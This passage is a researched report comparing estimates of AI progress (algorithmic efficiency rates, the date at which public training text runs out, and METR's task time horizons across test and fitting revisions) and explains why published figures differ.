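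An analyst could detect a shorter pause by looking at several models together. If models scatter around the trend by a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude) and the trend before the pause is known exactly, a test at the 90% level on ten later models would have an 80% chance of detecting a delay of about four months that affected all of them. If the pause delayed only two models from one developer, it would have to last about nine months to have the same chance of being detected.

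For a two-week pause, keeping the data is clearly better than dropping them. If six yearly models follow a 5x-per-year trend, except that the last is 6% too low, the estimated growth rate falls only to 4.96x. Dropping the last model would remove this error but increase the standard error of the slope by about a third. Giving it less weight would also lose more precision than the correction justifies.

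The effect could be smaller still, because companies can keep installing chips while training is paused. A developer whose capacity grows 4x a year has about 5% more computing power after two weeks, and can use it to catch up when training resumes. Compute would then return to the old trend line. The open-ended September pause could have a larger effect, but compute estimates would show it only months later, after the affected models came out. Until then, developers' announcements are a better guide to how long training has stopped than any re-estimated growth rate.

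## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency from 2020 to 2026

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Better methods and data made up the difference. Forecasts of effective compute depend on how fast such gains accumulate. Published estimates of this rate range from about 1.6x to 60x a year, a wider spread than the 4x to 6x interval for compute growth.

### Two ways to infer the rate

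Measuring gains in algorithmic efficiency directly would require comparing the compute used to train a new model with the compute older methods would have needed to match it. The second amount is hypothetical, because nobody trains a model of today's size with the methods of 2019. Researchers therefore infer the rate of improvement from models that developers did train. They track either the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability or the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute.

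The two approaches agree only under a strong assumption. Suppose a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k·ln(F) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b rises as methods improve. If k never changes, a yearly rise of Δb lets a developer reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute, at any scale. With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.3, the saving is 6x. But if better methods also raise k, the saving grows with the amount of compute, and an analyst finds a different rate at 10²¹ FLOP than at 10²⁵.

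### Image classifiers and text prediction

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained popular open-source image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or 1.7x a year. They measured compute directly, but only for a level of accuracy that was seven years old by 2019.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also studied computer vision, using a statistical model of published results. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their 80% interval as 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.8x to 6x.

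For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. The scores give each model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token. They then fitted

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−α′·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−β′·t)

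Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the number of training tokens and t is the date in years. The first term is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little data. The two exponentials represent better methods, which have the same effect each year as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage.

Effective parameters double every (α/α′)·ln 2 years and effective data every (β/β′)·ln 2 years. Compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7x a year, which other researchers usually round to 3x. Their 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months corresponds to 5.3x to 1.8x a year.

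That interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that every developer has the same methods on a given date, and Parker Whitfill objected that this biases the result because compute and efficiency tend to rise together. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, accepts that growth might be up to nine times slower than he had estimated. He also lists a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x from updated data.

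### The Rosetta Stone scale

Text prediction does not capture most of what developers now improve through post-training. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, come closer, but new models soon score near the maximum, so few benchmarks cover a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They modelled the score of model m on benchmark b as

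score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so the researchers fixed the WinoGrande benchmark at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

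GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a small gap because the test is easy for both. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with both.

The fit uses 1,324 scores but no dates or compute figures, so it assumes no trend. The capability of record-setting models still rose steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of the method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

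To estimate efficiency, the researchers applied C = k·ln(F) + b in two steps. They first estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that Meta trained using the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The central estimate is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year, but it depends heavily on the family:

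| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x–10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x–10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x–50x) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the past improvement, so b rises faster, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. The estimate depends largely on twelve models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1x to 50x.

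Other methods gave different rates from the same collection of scores:

| Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7x (1.1x–6.5x) |
| k from four families, including distilled models | 5x |
| k from three Llama families | 6x (1x–50x) |
| Direct comparison at fixed capability | 10x (2x–400x) |
| One regression on compute and date | 20x (7x–40x) |

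The lowest figure is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. The single regression has the same difficulty separating the two.

For the direct comparison, the researchers took all models within a narrow band of capability, kept those that used less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through at least three. The bands overlap, so the ten resulting rates are not independent. The researchers repeated this at fixed compute and found a median capability gain of 0.4 units a year, ranging from 0.1 to 1.6. At a k of 0.168, 0.4 units corresponds to a factor of about 11 in compute, so the fixed-capability and fixed-compute estimates agree at the median, although individual results vary widely.

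Short intervals between models can make direct comparisons meaningless. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Converted to a yearly rate, that is an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The researchers consider their direct estimates less reliable than the 6x figure because few models meet the conditions for each comparison.

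### Catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, gives the highest estimate. The estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. This differs from frontier progress, which is how far improved methods raise the best capability that a given amount of compute can reach.

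Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that a capability is possible, can copy methods, and can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The catch-up rate determines how soon developers with small budgets can match today's best models. Effective compute at the frontier depends instead on the rate of efficiency gains there, which can't be measured directly from a list of models.

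Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set a threshold at every five points of the index and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median rate for 2023 to 2025 was 16x a year. A mean weighted by his judgement of each threshold was 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

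Much of the difference between the weighted mean of 57x and the median of 16x comes from the 45-point threshold, where the line covers only seven months and falls by almost 30,000x a year. Leaving that threshold out lowers the weighted mean to about 25x but hardly changes the median, so the median is the better summary of his results.

Some lines also start at too high a level of compute, which makes the fall in compute look steeper than it was. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with much less compute. GPT-4 scores 21.5 but counts as the first model above 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because weaker earlier models lack compute estimates or scores.

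Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that the result depended on models that used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which lowered the mean to 44x and left the median at 16x. Shah then withdrew that objection and agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress. He still expected the method to overestimate this progress, because developers may train newer models towards the benchmarks and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer.

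Two of Alibaba's Qwen models illustrate the last point. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, and outperformed it. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers. Scher thinks the cost of running models matters little for the risks he studies. His overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

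### Gains that grow with scale

Measured efficiency can keep rising without new inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the gains of 2012 to 2023 by experiment. They removed improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, while multiplying the individual reductions would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

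The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models of 2023. At that scale, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by a factor of 2.6.

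The total gain is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year over eleven years. The first two changes both depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithms. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 22,000-fold gain at 2.8x a year from the 2024 study of text prediction. A 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years is only 2.5x a year, so the yearly rates differ by more than the totals imply.

They also show that the rate depends on the older method used for comparison. In their example, developers train ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods, including a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. Efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers, because that saving is always 2x. They assume that compute grows 4.1x a year, so the 63% rate means that efficiency rises with roughly the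 cube root of compute.

The study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its largest LSTM experiments, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. The study also included no experiments on data quality. Still, researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a compatible conclusion in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

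The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides more complete data at small scale. Contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or 6.5x a year.

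Most of that gain came from ideas that already existed. METR attributes 6.7x to techniques that contestants imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0x to adaptations of earlier work and 1.6x to new inventions. The inventions alone amount to a gain of 1.3x a year.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates 1.6x a year from the same contest. The starting model resembles GPT-2, from 2019, so Gundlach spreads a roughly 30-fold gain over seven years instead of two. His rate measures how fast research advanced, while the 6.5x rate measures how fast contestants caught up with known research. Because the contest fixes the training data, the 1.6x rate excludes gains from using data better. Including them raises his estimate to about 2.2x, although this relies on uncertain details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

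### Definition, data period or acceleration

The estimates fall into two groups, depending on what researchers hold fixed:

| What stays fixed | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image-classification accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Text-prediction loss, from published models | 2012–2023 | 2.7x |
| Text-prediction loss, from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Loss and training data in the speedrun | 2019–2026 | 1.6x |
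| Capability on the Rosetta Stone scale | Up to 2025 | 6x |
| Benchmark index, catch-up only | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

Every rate based on image accuracy or text prediction is below 3x, while every central estimate based on a broad set of benchmarks is at least 6x. Much of this gap arises because benchmark scores include gains that text-prediction loss largely misses, such as those from post-training and from data that developers choose to improve particular skills.

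Catch-up estimates also omit some of the compute used to produce a model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, so this 33-fold saving excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer at the frontier can't save compute this way because it has no stronger model to learn from.

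A single advance raises the estimated growth rate more when the data cover a short period. The tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to early reasoning methods averages 3.2x a year over two years, but only 1.2x a year over eleven. Steady growth of 3x a year plus this one advance would therefore average 9.5x a year over two years, close to Ho's best guess of 10x a year for all training (80% interval: 2x to 50x). A one-time jump in 2024 could explain the higher recent rates without any lasting change in the growth rate.

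To show a real acceleration, one method would have to be applied to both an earlier and a later period. Scher partly tested this by using only data from July 2024 onwards, which raised his median from 16x to 17x and his weighted mean from 57x to 71x. The two samples overlap heavily, but the nearly unchanged median does not suggest a large acceleration. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3x, with an interval from 2x to 40x, and their estimate includes some post-training.

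The increase from 3x to 6x therefore comes mostly from a change in how efficiency is measured. The Rosetta Stone results alone range from 2.7x to 20x on the same set of scores, and neither a different period nor acceleration can explain that range.

### Effective compute three years ahead

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the choice of efficiency rate has a large effect on a three-year forecast:

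| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 8x | 512-fold |
| 3x | 15x | 3,375-fold |
| 6x | 30x | 27,000-fold |

Raising algorithmic efficiency growth from 3x to 6x multiplies the forecast by eight, while lowering compute growth from 5x to 4x about halves it. At 3x, effective compute would reach 27,000-fold growth about nine months later than at 6x. Mistakenly using the 16x catch-up rate would give a forecast of 512,000-fold growth.

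Forecasts of capability differ much less, provided that the forecaster takes k and the efficiency rate from the same fit. On the Rosetta Stone scale, capability rises by k·ln(5) + Δb a year when compute grows 5x. Three of the published fits give:

| Source of k | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute after three years | Rise in capability | Rise if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
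| All models | 2.7x | 2,500-fold | 1.7 units | 0.6 units |
| Three Llama families | 6x | 27,000-fold | 1.7 units | 0.9 units |
| Llama 3.1 only | 20x | 1,000,000-fold | 1.8 units | 1.2 units |

The forecasts of effective compute differ 400-fold, but the forecasts of capability are nearly the same. Both fits match the same past improvement, so the one with the higher efficiency rate has a lower return to compute (k). Taking the rate from one fit and k from the other therefore causes errors. For example, combining the 6x rate with the k from all models predicts a rise of 2.2 units, about a third more than either fit predicts on its own.

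The efficiency estimate matters most if compute growth slows. With compute frozen, the highest forecast is twice the lowest (last column). All three forecasts could be too high, because they assume that methods improve at the same rate whether or not compute grows. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some efficiency gains depend on scale, part of the improvement would stop when compute stopped growing.

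## The forecast date at which public text runs out

Unlike compute and algorithmic efficiency, the other two inputs to AI progress, training data may run out. Language models learn mostly from published text, and training sets have grown much faster than people write. Researchers at Epoch AI have forecast when the largest training set will need all the suitable text in existence. Their central estimate moved from 2024 to 2028 between two versions of the same paper.

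### Two curves and the date they meet

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the stock of text with the size of the largest training set. If both grow exponentially, they meet after

t = log10(S/D) / (g − s)

years. S is the stock today, D is the largest training set today, and g and s are their growth rates in orders of magnitude a year.

The researchers based their estimate of the stock on what developers then treated as high-quality text. Three well-known training sets were about half web material, and the rest was mainly books, scientific papers, code and news. The researchers estimated how much text exists in digital books, papers and public code, and assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a larger set of the same kind. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, which they expected to grow 4% to 5% a year, in line with the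 world economy.

The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and training sets had been doubling in size every 15.8 months. The first projection extended this trend. The second was based on compute and used scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data. Under those laws, the best training set size for a given compute budget grows with the square root of that budget. Under both projections, high-quality text would run out in 2024.

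Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a new version of *Will we run out of data?*, kept the two curves but changed the stock. They counted all public human text good enough for training, and allowed for models learning from the same text more than once. In the table, brackets hold the published intervals, and word counts are converted at 0.8 words per token:

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
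| Stock, in trillions of tokens | 11 (6–21) | 300 (100–1,000) |
| Largest training set, in trillions of tokens | 2.5 | about 10 |
| Yearly growth of training sets | 1.7x (1.5x–2.1x) | 2.4x (1.9x–3.0x) |
| Date of full use | mid-2024 (mid-2023 to late 2025) | 2028 (2026–2032) |

The formula reproduces the later date, since going from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens is 1.48 orders of magnitude, which takes 3.9 years at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. For the 2022 inputs, it gives late 2025, more than a year after the median from the full probabilistic model. The formula is better for estimating how the date changes with each input than for estimating the date itself.

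The two date ranges do not overlap. The 2022 range allowed for errors in the numbers but not for a change in which text counts as usable. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), their summary of the first version, Villalobos and colleagues called the model uncertainty very high and noted that developers might learn to extract good text from poor sources. Epoch AI staff, when polled, gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

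Readers could easily confuse running out of text with slowing down. In April 2024, a Stanford study made headlines by predicting that the largest models could run out of new text that year. But according to *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024), the study's leader thought AI companies would not feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

### New data and new assumptions

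Most of the forecast's shift from 2024 to 2028 came from two experimental findings of 2023 rather than a new count of the world's text. Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because web text is much more abundant, this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text several times and learn nearly as much each time, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

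Together, the findings account for a 10- to 25-fold increase out of a total of about 30-fold. Training sets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which means they double every nine and a half months. At that rate, filtered web text delayed the forecast date by about 1.8 years and repeated training delayed it by 0.8 to 1.8 years.

Villalobos and colleagues had already counted much of this text in 2022, but in a separate category of low-quality text. They estimated that category at between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words and expected it to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 stock is equivalent to about 240 trillion words, which is within that range. In effect, better filtering moved a large amount of text from the low-quality category to the usable one.

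The new data on training sets, by contrast, showed faster growth, which moved the forecast date earlier. At the 2022 version's growth rate of 1.7x a year, the largest set would have had about 5.5 trillion tokens by April 2024, but Meta's Llama 3, released that month, used 15 trillion. At the old rate, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would have lasted until about 2030.

When the researchers revised their stock estimate in 2024, Llama 3 had already passed the old figure of 11 trillion tokens, within a few months of the predicted date. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 models, trained on 30 trillion tokens, passed even the upper end of the old estimate. The 2022 forecast was therefore quite accurate about how much text developers would use by when, but wrong that this amount was a limit.

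### Why the growth rate matters more than the stock

The stock enters the formula through its logarithm, so doubling it delays the crossing by one doubling time of the training sets, however far away the crossing is. The growth rate divides the whole distance, so a change in it has more effect the longer the forecast. Starting from 10 trillion tokens and ignoring growth in the stock, the years until full use are:

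| Stock, in trillions of tokens | Sets grow 1.7x a year | 2.4x a year | 3.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 600 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

With growth of 2.4x a year, doubling the stock from 300 trillion to 600 trillion tokens delays the forecast date by less than ten months. Slowing growth to 1.7x a year delays it by two and a half years. The tenfold uncertainty in the stock and the uncertainty in growth, from 1.9x to 3.0x a year, each spread the date over about two and a half years, even though the stock range is much wider.

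The stock still mattered more in the actual revision, because its estimate changed by a factor of 30, or almost five doublings. A forecaster who expects ordinary measurement errors should focus on the growth rate, but should check the stock first if they suspect that the definition of usable text is wrong.

How developers divide compute between model size and data also changes the date. The compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model used about ten times the optimal ratio. For a fixed amount of compute, raising the ratio by a factor of k multiplies the tokens needed by √k. If compute grows 5x a year, compute-optimal training sets grow 2.2x, so training at five times the optimal ratio brings the date forward by one year, and training at a hundred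 times the ratio brings it forward by almost three. This matches the projections by Villalobos and colleagues, in which the date of full use moves from 2028 to 2027 and 2025, respectively.

After public text runs out, developers could keep enlarging their models while holding the amount of training text constant. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off.

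### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI now estimates that language training sets grow 3.7x a year, which is probably too high for forecasting the largest sets. Its table goes back to 2010, and many early models were trained on fewer than a million words. The disappearance of such small models can inflate the growth rate, as it probably did for median compute in 2024. Training sets grew about 97-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, or 2.5x a year, close to the rate in the 2024 paper.

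Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are the second-highest figure in the table, after the 150 trillion listed for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. The gpt-oss-120b figure is half the estimated stock. Dividing the model's estimated compute by six operations for each of the 5.1 billion parameters it uses per token gives roughly the same number, so Epoch AI may have inferred the figure from compute. In that case, it could include text the model generated during reinforcement learning. Without better evidence, the figure should not be used to estimate the trend for human text.

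The published figures for 2026 are no higher than Qwen3's. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for its larger model, up from 15 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, or growth of about 1.7x a year. If the largest training sets had grown 2.4x a year since Llama 3, they would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026. At 3.7x a year, they would have reached about 200 trillion.

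Growth in dataset size may have slowed, or developers may not have disclosed their largest datasets. Epoch AI's table gives no dataset size for any Claude or Gemini model, but compute gives a rough idea of how much data such models would need. A compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would use about 40 trillion tokens. A smaller model trained with the same compute at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would use about 130 trillion, which is still less than half of the central estimate of the stock of public text.

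If training sets grow from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, the same stock would last until about the end of 2028 at 2.4x a year, or the second half of 2030 at 1.7x. Both dates are within the range forecast in 2024. No published training set matches the extreme case, in which developers used a hundred times the optimal ratio and exhausted the stock by 2025.

### Synthetic text and reinforcement learning

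In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues left synthetic text, which AI models generate, out of the stock. They considered it poorly understood and reliably useful only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Developers have since used it much more broadly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, equal to about 40% of the mix.

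About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text. DatologyAI selected good documents and had models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in a more instructive style. Rephrasing produces new tokens but still starts from human text, so it resembles repeated training on the same text with more variety. It could raise the effective stock in the same way, though by how much is unclear. The report evaluates the data preparation only as a whole, through the finished model's test results, and DatologyAI's team helped write it.

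If developers can use compute to make more training text, the stock no longer grows independently of demand. A shortage would give them a reason to make more, so the simple crossing date would be too early. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* relies on this possibility. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, and that synthetic data, images, video and other material should make up for the lack of text. Scaling Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens by the square root of 1,000 gives about 1,100 trillion, just above the upper end of the 2024 stock estimate. Human text alone would probably not be enough for such runs at the compute-optimal ratio.

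Reinforcement learning requires tasks on which attempts can be scored reliably, not more human text. DeepSeek used it to train separate versions of V4 for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. A count of public words is weak evidence of how many good tasks exist, and neither version of the forecast included an estimate of that number.

However, DeepSeek did not replace text with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports more than twice as many pre-training tokens as its predecessor. Developers still want more text, but they are no longer limited to the 11 trillion tokens counted as the high-quality supply in the 2022 forecast. The larger stock of public text could still limit them around 2030 if filtering, repetition and synthetic text stop extending it.

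## METR's time horizons after a change of test and a change of model

Growth in compute, data and efficiency matters to forecasters mainly because it makes AI systems more capable. METR measures this by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since changed the tasks, corrected an error in its curve fitting and begun to run out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Its estimates changed partly because models improved and partly because the measurement changed.

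### From pass rates to a doubling time

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than the person would, so the horizon does not measure how long the model works.

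The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where reliable times are missing, METR relies mostly on expert estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The probability of success on a task of length t is

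p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 give an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. These values imply 82% success on one-hour tasks and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. They also imply 30% success on 48-hour tasks, although the test contains no task longer than 30 hours.

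The second step is the same as for training compute. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date and calculates the doubling time from its slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first step does not use release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into the horizons.

METR's time horizon for any single model is imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thinks the slope of the trend matters more than any one model's value. Horizons have risen from seconds to hours, so the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

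### The January 2026 test

In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 others, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

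METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Of the seven models for which METR lists both values, six stayed inside their old 95% intervals. But lower values for old models and higher values for new ones make the trend steeper:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old test | Doubling time, new test | Growth per year, new test | 167-hour horizon, new test |
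|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | February 2027 |

The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which METR treats as a month of work, if it grew at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5's new value of 320 minutes. Using the old test's value and its rate since 2023, the date would be March 2028, six months later than with the new test.

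The unchanged figure for the whole series is weak evidence that the two tests agree. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both fits use the same values for the three oldest models, which strongly influence the slope. The new points also fit a straight line slightly less well.

METR's comparison since 2023 uses somewhat different AI models for the two tests, so the choice of models could explain some of the change. Seven models have horizons on both tests. A line through their old horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through their new horizons gives 138 days. This 21% fall matches the one in METR's own figures, with the same models and release dates in both fits. The new test therefore explains essentially the whole revision to the doubling time since 2023. The change of test in January 2026 made no AI model more capable, but a forecaster comparing only the two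 published rates could easily have concluded that progress had accelerated.

Newer AI models had already shortened the doubling time before the test changed. On the old test, it was 196 days for the whole series but 109 days since 2024. A forecaster who moved from 196 to 89 days in January 2026 was therefore changing both the time window and the test. On a log scale, the later window accounted for about three-quarters of the drop and the new test for the other quarter.

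METR also ran several models in ways that separate the new software from the new tasks. The table gives horizons in minutes:

| AI model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

The new software slightly lowered the horizons of o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the new tasks raised them by more. Random variation between runs also contributes to the changes, since METR got both 57 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new test.

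METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the old and new doubling times estimate different quantities, and neither corrects the other. METR considers the new set better, mainly because it covers long tasks more fully. With the new set, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

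### A fitting error and other choices of curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected both tests. Its code was supposed to find the h and β that made each model's results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β² (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow.

A strong model passes most of the test, so its 50% point lies close to the longest tasks. A curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too high. For weak models, the same error tends to make the horizon too low. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

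The effect on the trend is much smaller. If the correction had cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left the other six models unchanged, the doubling time across all seven would have risen only from 138 to 141 days.

METR then checked how far other reasonable choices would move the estimates. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive:

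| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, with the regularization error | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected estimate | 12.0 hours |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

The horizon fell to 9 hours when METR assumed the model had done better than it really did, which seems paradoxical. The cause is the model's occasional failures on very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower and moves the 50% point to longer tasks, so removing them makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

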